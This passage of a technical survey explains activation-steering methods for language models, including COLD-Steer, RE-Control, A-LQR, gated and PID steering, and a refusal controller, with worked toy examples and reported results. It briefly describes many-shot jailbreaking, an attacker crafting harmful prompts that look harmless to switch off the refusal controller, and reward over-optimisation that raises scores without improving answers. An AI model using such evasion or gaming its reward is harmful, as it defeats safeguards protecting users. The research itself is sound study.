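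The learned edits can also fail if the frozen model changes. If the steps in the example tripled the number instead of doubling it, the learned edits of 0.8 and 0.4 would take the number to 11.8. Someone with the explicit formula could replace the 2 with a 3 and calculate the right edits, −0.9 and −0.3, but the hypernetwork would need more training.

Still, training through the frozen model has an advantage because the loss directly measures the probability of the desired text. An explicit response model can accurately predict something that does not matter for the text.

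### Estimating the effect of a gradient step

Sharma and Trivedi's COLD-Steer starts from a few examples of the desired behaviour instead of a written instruction. Without training a controller, it estimates how slight fine-tuning on those examples would change the model's activations, then adds that change to the activations.

Let Z(*x*; θ) be the activation at some layer for the prompt *x*, where θ stands for the weights that the activation depends on. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, averaged over the examples. A gradient step of size η changes the weights to θ − η*g*, and to first order the activation moves by

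ΔZ(*x*) ≈ −η (dZ/dθ) *g*

The factor dZ/dθ depends on the prompt, so the shift does too. Calculating it directly would require a backward pass for every new prompt. Sharma and Trivedi reject this because it would take three to four times as much computation as normal use, and they propose two shortcuts instead.

COLD-FD (FD stands for finite difference) runs the prompt through the model twice, once with weights θ and once with θ + ε*g*, where ε is tiny. Dividing the difference between the two activations by ε gives the derivative along *g*. The second run needs a slightly changed copy of the weights, but the original weights produce the answer.

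COLD-Kernel avoids the second run by assuming that a weight change that moves the activation for one example moves it by the same amount for every other prompt. COLD-Kernel therefore produces an ordinary steering vector. Sharma and Trivedi show that the familiar difference between mean activations is a special case of COLD-Kernel with a particular loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 2, and its activation is Z = θ*x*. One training example has *x* = 1, and its activation should be 3 instead of 2. With the loss ½(Z − 3)², the gradient with respect to θ is −1, so a step of size 0.5 would raise θ to 2.5. For a new prompt with *x* = 4, the activation would rise from 8 to 10. COLD-FD can find this shift of 2 without taking the step. Lowering θ by 0.01 lowers the activation by 0.04, so raising θ by 0.5 should raise the activation by 2. COLD-Kernel would add 0.5 to the activation for any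 *x*.

The main experiment covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. The model had to choose between an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and each method received 50 examples with both answers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the seven behaviours.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 62 | 49 |
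| Difference between mean activations | 72 | 53 |
| One trained vector | 69 | 57 |
| COLD-Kernel | 63 | 49 |
| COLD-FD | 84 | 93 |

COLD-FD did far better than the alternatives, while COLD-Kernel hardly changed the model's choices, so letting the shift depend on the prompt seems to matter a lot here.

The gains were much smaller when the model had to write freely. A judge model rated how well Llama-2-7B-chat's texts showed the behaviours, and COLD-FD raised the average from 2.9 to 3.5 out of 10. On Llama-2-7B without chat training, COLD-FD scored 4.5, the same as no steering, and steering with the difference between means scored 4.7.

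Sharma and Trivedi suggest that multiple-choice examples are a poor guide for writing. The choice of layer may also contribute. In the multiple-choice tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, COLD-FD usually worked best at layer 30 of 32. An edit that late can easily change which answer letter gets the higher score, but Sinii and colleagues found that a vector at the last layer mostly affects the first word of a text.

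COLD-Kernel, the cruder method, did better on another task, in which the model had to match how members of a demographic group had answered opinion surveys, with ten examples per group. For Black respondents, it reduced the divergence between the model's answer distribution and the group's from 2.43 to 0.86, while COLD-FD reduced it only to 2.14. Sharma and Trivedi suspect that ε was too large for this loss, but a smaller value didn't help, and they don't settle on a cause.

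These experiments measure the model's answers, but they don't compare the estimated shift with the activations of a model that has taken the gradient step. The good results on multiple-choice questions are therefore only indirect evidence that the estimate is accurate. COLD-Steer also estimates the effect of changing the weights and doesn't predict how the edit itself will affect the layers after it.

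COLD-FD also has to store *g*, which took 3.1 billion numbers for one task on Llama-2-7B. Keeping only the 5.3 million largest entries reduced accuracy on that task from 72% to 64%, which is below the unsteered model's 68%.

### Predicting the reward of the finished answer

RE-Control, an older method from *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), trains a small network called a value function to predict the reward that the frozen model's finished answer will get. The network's input is the frozen model's last-layer activation partway through the answer. A separate model, trained on human preferences between answers, assigns the reward.

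To collect training data, Kong and colleagues let the unsteered model write several answers to each prompt and had the reward model score them. The value function V then has to satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(*s*ₜ) = E[V(*s*ₜ₊₁)]

Here *s*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, and E is the average over the tokens the model might generate next. At the end of the answer, V equals the reward. For example, if a half-written answer is equally likely to end with a reward of 1 or 0, its value is 0.5.

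To steer, RE-Control starts with an edit *u* = 0 and repeats this update several times for each token:

*u* ← *u* + α∇V(*s*ₜ + *u*)

The gradient ∇V points in the direction that increases the predicted reward fastest, and α is the step size. The frozen model then generates its next token from the edited activation. No transformer layers follow the edit, so it can influence the rest of the answer only through that token.

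This response model is explicit, since anyone can read the predicted reward before and after an edit. However, it reduces the whole answer to one number, which it learned to predict from the unsteered model, so a large edit moves the activation outside its training data. Kong and colleagues found that the average reward rose and then fell as the step size increased. As the number of updates increased, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence scores dropped to nearly zero. They call this reward over-optimisation, meaning that the edits raise the score without improving the answer. RE-Control therefore keeps α and the number of updates small.

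Within those limits, the method worked well on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Kong and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether answers were more helpful and harmless than reference answers. In four comparisons, RE-Control's win rate was 10.2% to 24.6% higher than that of a fixed vector taken from a linear reward predictor. RE-Control combined with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless answers beat the strongest alternative by 7.6% to 19.0%. The GPT-4 comparison is more convincing than the average reward, because RE-Control was trained to raise scores from the same reward model used to calculate that average.

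### Treating layers as time steps

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, predict how an edit travels from layer to layer. Their method, A-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool for controlling machines. Engineers normally use it on systems that change over time. Skifstad and colleagues let each transformer block be one time step:

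*z*ₖ₊₁ = φₖ(*z*ₖ) + *u*ₖ

Here *z*ₖ is the activation of the latest token as it enters block *k*, φₖ is what the block computes, and *u*ₖ is the edit. A-LQR edits the activation at every layer, but only for that token.

The regulator needs linear steps, like the doubling in the example, but blocks are nonlinear. Skifstad and colleagues therefore replace each block with a linear approximation around a reference activation *z̄*ₖ:

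φₖ(*z̄*ₖ + δ) ≈ φₖ(*z̄*ₖ) + Aₖδ

Aₖ is the block's *Jacobian*, a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the local rate at which the *i*-th output number changes as the *j*-th input number changes. In the toy system, the Jacobian is the number 2.

The regulator then minimises a total cost with two parts. One part penalises distance from the target at each step, weighted by a matrix Q, and the other penalises the size of the edits, weighted by a matrix R. The toy example required the number to reach 6 exactly. A regulator would instead minimise a sum such as

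(6 − *x*(2))² + *u*(0)² + *u*(1)²

It solves this backwards, from the last step to the first. Doubling alone would take a start of 1.5 to 3 and then to 6, so the reference path is 1.5, 3, 6. If the number is *d* below the path before the last step, an edit *u* leaves it 2*d* − *u* below at the end. The squared miss plus the squared edit is then (2*d* − *u*)² + *u*², which is smallest at *u* = *d*, where it equals 2*d*². If the number is *d* below the path one step earlier, an edit *u* leaves it 2*d* − *u* below, so the last step will add 2(2*d* − *u*)² to the total. Minimising *u*² + 2(2*d* − *u*)² gives *u* = 4*d*/3.

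The actual start, 1, is 0.5 below the path, so the first edit is 0.67. That brings the number to 2.67, which is 0.33 below 3, so the second edit is 0.33. The number ends at 5.67. Closing the rest of the gap would increase the penalty on edits by more than it would reduce the penalty on the miss. A heavier penalty on the miss moves the edits towards 0.8 and 0.4.

The multipliers 4/3 and 1 are called gains. A-LQR does the same backward calculation, known as the Riccati recursion, with matrices to get a gain matrix Kₖ for each layer.

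It also needs a target. At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues take the usual difference between mean activations on contrasting prompts, such as benign and toxic ones. This difference has a length μₖ and a direction *v*ₖ. The target is for the activation's component along *v*ₖ to equal λμₖ, where the user chooses λ. The edit is

*u*ₖ = (λμₖ − *v*ₖ·*z*ₖ) Kₖ*v*ₖ

The factor in brackets is the distance between the current activation and the target. A-LQR measures it again at each layer, which is a form of feedback control. Suppose the target is 3 and the activation's component along *v*ₖ is 1, which is 2 short. If Kₖ*v*ₖ is (0.5, 0.1), the edit is (1.0, 0.2).

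A-LQR pushes along Kₖ*v*ₖ, a direction that accounts for what later layers will do with the edit, whereas a simpler method would push along *v*ₖ itself. For any one behaviour, Kₖ*v*ₖ is constant at each layer, so A-LQR amounts to one steering vector per layer, with a strength that depends on the activation. The response model affects only the choice of these vectors.

The edits are optimal only for the approximate problem. The backward calculation assumes a fixed reference path, but A-LQR sets its target relative to the model's actual activation. The steps are also not exactly linear, which raises the question of how good the approximation is.

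### How linear the layers are

Calculating Jacobians for every new prompt would take too long, so for A-LQR, Skifstad and colleagues calculate one set, at the mean activations of the prompts that show the desired behaviour, and reuse it. This works only if each block, as well as being smooth, has a similar Jacobian at other activations.

The function *f*(*x*) = *x*² shows that a smooth function can have different slopes at different points. At *x* = 3 its slope is 6, and the linear approximation for *f*(3.1) is 9.6, close to the true 9.61. At *x* = 4 the slope is 8. Reusing the slope of 6 there gives 16.6 for *f*(4.1), while the true value is 16.81. This error is 21 times larger, even though the function is just as smooth at both points.

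Skifstad and colleagues calculated 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, at activations from different prompts, and compared them in pairs. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the directions of two matrices' largest outputs are. For unrelated prompts, it reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts that were all about clouds, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. They used randomly generated matrices as a baseline and found similar patterns in two Llama models and a Qwen model.

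Scores of 0.5 leave a lot of room for error, and steering usually works best in middle layers. The score also compares only the directions of the Jacobians' outputs, not the inputs that cause them. For example, if one matrix copies the first input number to the first output and another copies the second input number to the first output, their outputs lie along the same line and they score a perfect 1. But an edit to the first input number would change only the first matrix's output. A controller that reuses a Jacobian needs the inputs to match as well.

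Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far an activation can drift from its reference path when a regulator corrects it. At each layer, the correction shrinks or stretches the deviation, and two errors add to it. One comes from the block's nonlinearity and grows with the square of the deviation. The other arises because the reference path is an average of many activation paths, and the model would not follow that average on its own. If every corrected layer halves the deviation and then adds 0.1, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and settles near 0.2. If every layer instead doubles it before adding 0.1, it grows to 2.1, 4.3 and 8.7.

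In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. The bound was looser for unusual inputs, such as a Japanese prompt with a reference path taken from code, but the measured deviation stayed stable. These runs are better evidence than the similarity scores because they test the approximation while a controller is using it.

It isn't a guarantee, though. The researchers estimated the bound's constants from sampled runs, so they could be too small for a new prompt. Also, the proof is for a regulator that corrects the whole deviation from a fixed path, whereas A-LQR corrects only the part along *v*ₖ.

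### Steering results

In a toxicity test, eight models continued 1,000 prompts, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations. The most useful comparison is with S-PID, a controller that Skifstad and colleagues built for this purpose. It has the same targets but uses a standard feedback rule that reacts to errors without a model of the layers. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, followed by perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to Mistral-7B. A large rise in perplexity usually means the text has become incoherent.

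| Model | Unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 / 8.9 | 0.04 / 192.0 | 0.04 / 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 / 9.0 | 0.80 / 11.7 | 0.18 / 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.40 / 9.0 | 0.66 / 375.9 | 0.12 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 / 6.7 | 0.66 / 8.1 | 0.12 / 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 / 8.3 | 0.20 / 8.8 | 0.14 / 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 / 8.3 | 0.60 / 8.2 | 0.12 / 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72 / 8.6 | 0.28 / 8.9 | 0.22 / 8.8 |
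| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 / 7.7 | 2.32 / 6.7 | 1.12 / 7.9 |

A-LQR reduced toxicity on every model. The reported figures range from a 5-fold reduction on the 70B model to 110-fold on the smallest, although Skifstad and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold across all models. Many of the differences between methods are tiny in absolute terms. With 1,000 prompts per run, 0.12% is about one toxic text.

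A-LQR's advantage over S-PID depends on the steering strength, λ. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, S-PID removed more toxicity than A-LQR at each λ up to 1.5. A-LQR probably stops short of its target, as the regulator in the toy example did at 5.67. At higher λ, S-PID's text usually became repetitive, while A-LQR damaged the text much less at values up to 2.5.

It is fairer to compare the methods at settings with similar toxicity, and doing so gives mixed results. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR at λ = 2.5 left 1.3% of texts toxic, with 55% of word pairs unique, while S-PID at λ = 1 left 2.7% toxic, with 54% unique. On Gemma-2-2B, S-PID did slightly better on both measures. It left 0.4% toxic, with 58% unique, at λ = 1.5, compared with 1.0% and 56% for A-LQR at λ = 2.5.

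The case for prediction is stronger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 53.2 to 61.5 with S-PID and to 76.3 with A-LQR. But on Llama-3-8B, S-PID scored 63.0 and A-LQR 63.6, so using the Jacobians made almost no difference. On the larger Qwen models (14B and 32B), a side effect was that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 7 points.

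None of these comparisons includes a prompting baseline. They also don't involve written instructions, since A-LQR gets its directions from contrasting prompts. Its formula would work equally well with a direction *v*ₖ that a hypernetwork generated from a description, provided the stored Jacobians were still valid for the new behaviour.

A-LQR requires tuning but no training. Raising Q cuts toxicity further but soon makes the text incoherent. Skifstad and colleagues found workable values by trial. The gain matrices for an 8-billion-parameter Llama take 2 GB of memory, and A-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second. Much of this overhead seems avoidable when the behaviour is fixed, because the edit only needs the vector Kₖ*v*ₖ. Storing that vector takes 4,096 numbers per layer, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

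### Predicting activations and predicting text

A controller can predict the next activation closely and still mispredict what the model will write. In the restaurant-review example, suppose it predicts a final activation of (1.1, 1.0) when the true one is (1.0, 1.1). Each number is off by only 0.1, but the predicted activation makes "terrible" the more likely word, when the model is actually more likely to write "excellent". The chosen word then becomes part of the input for every later token, so it influences the rest of the review.

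A-LQR plans through the layers for one token, then applies the same gains to the next token, regardless of what the model has just written. RE-Control's value function looks ahead to the end of the answer, but it predicts only the answer's reward.

| Method | What it predicts | What the experiments tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HyperSteer | Nothing separately | Text |
| COLD-Steer | The activation after a gradient step | Choices between answers, and text |
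| RE-Control | The reward of the finished answer | Text |
| A-LQR | The activation at the next layer | Activations and text, in separate experiments |

Because A-LQR's two kinds of test were separate, they don't show that more accurate tracking leads to better text. An experiment on story openings comes closest to connecting them. Skifstad and colleagues had Llama-3-8B continue "Once upon a time" while steering it towards both football and church, using the same λ for each. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the share of stories involving football rose from 14% to 90%, but the share involving church rose only from 2% to 62%. Raising λ reliably increased both, but a user who wanted church in 90% of stories would have to find the right λ by generating stories and counting.

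## Setting the strength and correcting it during generation

Even with a good steering vector *v*, a person or a rule still has to set the strength *m*, which is how far to push along *v*. The frozen model's output doesn't change if *m* is too small, and it stops being fluent or stops answering the question if *m* is too large.

### What happens as the strength rises

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed this trade-off in a simplified language model. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that the steering vector is a difference between mean activations. The steered probability of a word *z* is then proportional to

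*p*(*z*) · e^(*m* · *r*(*z*))

Here *p*(*z*) is the unsteered probability of the word *z*, and *r*(*z*) is its average log-probability in texts that show the wanted behaviour minus its average in the contrasting texts.

Suppose the wanted behaviour is joy, and *r* is 0 for "fine", 1 for "pleasant" and 2 for "ecstatic". For one prompt, the probabilities might change like this:

| Strength | "fine" | "pleasant" | "ecstatic" |
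| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

As the strength increases, "pleasant" becomes more likely and then less likely, although it is a joyful word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words follow this pattern, while the few with the highest *r* keep becoming more likely until no other words are likely. A useful strength makes joyful words likely but still leaves the model several to choose from.

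That strength depends on the prompt. In the example, "pleasant" peaks at a strength of 2.25. If another prompt started with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the word would peak at 0.8.

For small strengths, steering increases the cross-entropy on the training text in proportion to the square of *m*, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts overall performance, but a small increase isn't a fault in itself, because they measure it on ordinary text and steering is meant to make the model's predictions differ from ordinary text.

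At very large strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the model's output. Transformers rescale the final activation to a standard size before the unembedding, so when *mv* is much larger than everything else in the sum, the rescaled activation points almost entirely in the direction of *v*.

The simplified model also unrealistically assumes that each word belongs to exactly one concept, but the main patterns still appeared in experiments on eleven language models. The share of answers showing the behaviour mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation became the most likely next token.

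The same value of *m* can also be weak at one layer and overwhelming at another, because activations differ in length between layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore defines strength as a fraction of the activation's length. At a strength of 0.2, the method adds a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 50, and a vector of length 40 to an activation of length 200.

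### Steering as a change in prior odds

The examples in a prompt can also push a model towards a behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both effects with one formula. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a behaviour, such as answering like a narcissist. Steering changes the prior odds, meaning the odds of the behaviour before the model gets any examples, and each example then counts as evidence:

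log odds = *am* + *b* + γN^(1−α)

The odds are the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. The starting log odds are *b*, *a* measures how strongly the model responds to steering, and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The constants γ and α determine how quickly the evidence adds up, and each further example usually adds less than the one before.

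Bigelow and colleagues don't report their fitted constants, so the values used here, *a* = 2, *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, are only illustrative. With 16 examples, the last term is √16 = 4. At a strength of 1, the log odds are 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, a probability of 50%.

| Strength | No examples | 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% |

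Raising the strength from 0 to 1 increases the probability by less than 2 percentage points when the prompt has no examples, but by 38 when it has 16. Bigelow and colleagues call such shifts sudden, although the log odds change smoothly. Near 50%, a small change in log odds changes the probability a lot. Testing a strength of 1 only on short prompts would therefore make it seem nearly harmless.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

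N\* = (−(*am* + *b*)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the example, N\* is 36 without steering and 4 at a strength of 2. Steering against the behaviour, with a strength of −1, raises it to 64. Many-shot jailbreaking attacks a model by filling the prompt with examples of it misbehaving. According to the formula, a fixed negative strength increases the number of examples the attack needs, but enough examples still overcome the steering.

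The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of yes-or-no questions about personas such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. Bigelow and colleagues combined 29 strengths with 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. For each combination they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts, and they fitted the four constants to these averages. On strengths left out of the fitting, predictions correlated with measurements at 0.98. The correlation was also 0.98 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.87 for personas the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science.

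These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths used to fit the formula, and many of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The formula also fits averages better than single outputs, so it can't give the right strength for a particular prompt.

It also fails at large strengths. For the moral nihilism personas, Bigelow and colleagues relied on it only for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Far outside the usable range, the model's answers drifted towards 50% yes and 50% no, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained.

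### Schedules and simple rules

A fixed strength stays the same regardless of what happens during an answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes several simple schedules for varying it. One steers only the last prompt token and possibly the first few generated tokens. Others reduce the strength linearly or exponentially. For example, a linear schedule that starts at 2 and reaches 0 at token 100 gives a strength of 1 at token 50.

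Steering can stop early because the first words often determine the rest of the output. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a decaying strength for reasoning tasks, so that steering starts a chain of thought and the model continues it by itself.

A schedule sets the steering strength using only the token's position. Dynamic Activation Composition, an older rule that *One Token Can Be Enough* also covers, compares the model's next-token probabilities without steering and at maximum strength, and steers weakly where they hardly differ. In FLAS, the flow time sets the overall strength, and the velocity field already varies the edit from token to token.

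### A gate for each token

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte use prompting to guide where steering should be strong. They run the same answer through the model with and without an instruction in the prompt, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The instruction changes the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a constant vector changes them equally at every token.

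Their method learns a gate that imitates this pattern:

*h* ← *h* + *m* · max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*) · *v*

The vector *w* and the number *b* determine how strongly to steer at each token, and *m* scales the whole effect. If *w* is (1, 0), *b* is −1 and *m* is 1, an activation of (3, 1) receives 2*v*, and an activation of (0.5, 1) receives nothing.

Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training objectives. One minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those produced by prompting, at the steered layer and every later one. The other maximises the probability of the prompted answer. For personas, they first discarded prompted answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the gate was trained only on examples where prompting had worked.

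The persona experiments covered evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. For a fair comparison, each method's strength was adjusted until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. The table gives trait scores out of 100 for gates and vectors trained to imitate the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
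| Gated vector, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Gated vectors, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting baseline | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Gating helped a lot when only one layer was steered but made little difference when every layer was. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the right tokens.

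Gates mattered more for formatting instructions. Four models followed 11% to 19% of instructions when steered with single-layer constant vectors trained on the prompted answers, and 55% to 66% with gated ones. Part of this gap may be due to the strength *m*, which Heyman and Vandeputte fixed at 1 for both instead of tuning. Prompting did better than the single-layer gate on three of the four models, but combining the two beat prompting alone on all four. The combination raised Mistral-7B from 61.8% to 85.5%, though its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

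Each of these gates was trained for one behaviour. A gated vector has only about twice as many numbers as a plain one, so a hypernetwork could plausibly generate it from an instruction, but none of these experiments tested that.

### A controller that reads the prompt

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, train a small network to decide how strongly a model should be pushed to refuse. It reads the activations at the last prompt token in the last third of the layers. It outputs an overall scale *s* and a weight *w*ₗ between 0 and 1 for each layer *l*. The edit at layer *l* is

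Δ*h*ₗ = *s* · *w*ₗ · *m* · *d*

The fixed direction *d* is the average of the model's unembedding vectors for phrases such as "I cannot" minus the average for phrases such as "Sure", scaled to length 1.

Training pushes *s* towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on harmless ones, which makes the controller mainly a detector of harmful prompts. It never learns how the frozen model responds to the edit, so the developers have to find *m* by trial. They used *m* = 2. The table gives refusal rates before and after steering.

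| Model | ToxicChat (%) | Jailbreak prompts (%) | AdvBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 → 93.0 | 12.2 → 78.9 | 91.5 → 98.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0 → 91.0 | 12.0 → 78.0 | 91.1 → 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 → 95.0 | 14.0 → 81.7 | 10.2 → 98.2 |

On ToxicChat with the 8B Llama, the best of three older steering methods reached 49.6%. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the steered models' answers about half the time, so the controller didn't noticeably reduce helpfulness there, but Mistral-7B lost 4.4 points on HellaSwag and 2.9 on MMLU.

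The reported refusal rates may be too high. The main test for a refusal was based on the same phrases that define *d*, including "I don't". Steering towards those phrases makes them more likely even in an answer that goes on to help. Hegazy and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge only to supplement the phrase test.

The layer weights are also puzzling. The loss contains only *s*, so it doesn't train the weights directly. Hegazy and colleagues argue that it trains them indirectly, because both outputs share a hidden layer. But the final matrix that produces the weights gets no gradient from this loss, so it should stay close to its random starting values. The average weight was 0.509, about what an untrained output of this kind would give. Yet replacing the weights with 0.5 everywhere lowered refusals on ToxicChat from 93.0% to 71.8%. Repeating the training from several random starts would show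 whether the original weights worked well by chance.

Hegazy and colleagues warn that an attacker could write a harmful prompt whose activations look harmless, which would make the controller set *s* close to 0 and almost turn steering off.

### Feedback from layer to layer

A thermostat corrects a room's temperature by measuring how far it is from the target. Engineers often use a more elaborate version, the PID controller, which adds up three corrections. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply it across a model's layers:

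*u*(*k*) = K_p *r*(*k*) + K_i [*r*(0) + … + *r*(*k*−1)] + K_d [*r*(*k*) − *r*(*k*−1)]

The edit at layer *k* is *u*(*k*). The error *r*(*k*) is the mean activation on prompts with the wanted behaviour minus the mean on prompts without it. The gains K_p, K_i and K_d set the size of the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

The proportional term corrects the current error. Suppose the error starts at 4, and each layer subtracts the edit but adds a disturbance of 1. With K_p = 0.5, each edit is half the current error, so the error falls to 3, then 2.5, and settles at 2, where each edit only cancels the new disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues show that ordinary steering with differences between means works this way, so it leaves a lasting error.

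The integral term responds to the sum of past errors and removes the lasting error. With K_i = 0.1 added, the error falls to 0.05 after six layers. The accumulated sum then overcorrects, and the error reaches −0.26 before returning to zero.

The derivative term responds to the change in the error, so it weakens the edit when the error is falling quickly. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this reduces the first overshoot. In the toy example, setting K_d = 0.2 shrinks the first negative error from 0.13 to 0.09, but the largest negative error grows from 0.26 to 0.38 because the slower approach lets the sum of past errors build up. The gains therefore need to be tuned together.

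Like A-LQR, the theory treats each layer as linear, and assumes that a layer can stretch an error by at most a factor M. If proportional control alone shrinks the error to at most a fraction *q* at each layer, the system with the integral term is stable when *q* + M·K_i < 1. In the toy example, the sum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The integral term can cancel only the part of a disturbance that lies in directions the edits can reach. The idea of a lasting error also assumes that the disturbance settles to a steady value, which may not happen in a model with a few dozen different layers.

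In a toxicity test on 1,000 prompts, PID steering did slightly better than the same method with only the proportional term. Toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.68% for proportional steering. On Llama-3-8B they fell from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21%. The reported spreads over ten runs overlap on both models. MMLU accuracy dropped by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

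Nguyen and colleagues varied the gains on Gemma and got most of the improvement from raising K_i from 0 to 0.05. Large values of K_i made the results erratic when K_p was small, and a small derivative term helped prevent this.

All of this feedback happens while the developers compute the vectors. They measure *r*(*k*) on training prompts, and the finished vectors stay the same for every user. A-LQR instead measures the error in the activations of each new prompt.

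### Choosing a strength on validation prompts

All these methods still have an overall strength or a set of gains that someone must choose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding where the output breaks down, and then looking for the best strength below that point. A full procedure could look like this:

1. Set aside validation prompts that played no part in building the intervention and won't appear in the final test. Include some where the behaviour should stay unchanged, and some long conversations, since context can shift the threshold.
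2. Express strength as a fraction of the activation's length and try values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
3. Find the lowest strength at which a few tokens take nearly all the probability or different prompts get almost the same answer. Discard that strength and everything above it.
4. At each remaining strength, generate several answers per prompt and score the wanted behaviour, relevance and fluency separately.
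5. Choose the strength that shows the behaviour most often within a loss of quality fixed in advance. Try smaller steps where the scores change quickly.
6. Run the final test once, at the chosen strength.

For a hypernetwork, the validation set also needs held-out instructions, because one setting has to work for requests that nobody has tested.

The refusal controller for Llama-3.1-8B shows how the budget in step 5 works. The last column gives the percentage of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the steered model's answer, so 50% means no loss.

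| Strength (*m*) | Refusals on ToxicChat (%) | Win rate on ordinary requests (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| 1.0 | 68.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.0 | 93.0 | 49.8 |
| 2.5 | 94.3 | 47.8 |
| 4.0 | 95.1 | 42.1 |

If the acceptable loss on ordinary requests is one point, the best of these strengths is 2. Doubling it to 4 gains 2.1 points of refusals but loses 7.7 points on ordinary requests. This loss shows that the controller's scale isn't quite zero on harmless prompts, because otherwise changing *m* would have no effect there.

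A strength is probably too low if the behaviour is hardly more common than without steering, or if a higher setting improves it without reducing quality. Repetition, stray punctuation and answers that don't address the question suggest that it is too high. A sudden change in length can also be a warning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), answers grew from about 360 to 1,000 tokens when one method steered strongly towards compassion. Steering towards honesty left the length stable, so normal length doesn't prove that a strength is safe. The paper also measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model when that model is prompted for the wanted behaviour, which can reveal damage that doesn't affect length.

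If no strength increases the behaviour before the text becomes incoherent, the direction or the layer is probably wrong. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, possibly because their vectors did not capture the behaviour in that model.

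## When the controller and the model can be treated as players

The controllers described so far treat the frozen model as a system whose responses they can predict, measure and correct. Game theory can also describe the controller and the model as two players. A *player* is anything that chooses between actions, and its *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for it. Each player's payoff depends on what both players do.

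A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's action. Two actions form a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other. In a *common-payoff game*, both players always get the same payoff. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to an action first. The other, the follower, sees that action and plays its best response. Economists first studied such problems to describe leading and following firms (MacKay, Vicol and colleagues, 2019, *Self-Tuning Networks*).

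### A game with two edits

Suppose the controller can make edit 1 or edit 2, and the model can give response A or response B. The first number in each cell is the controller's payoff and the second is the model's.

| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Edit 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

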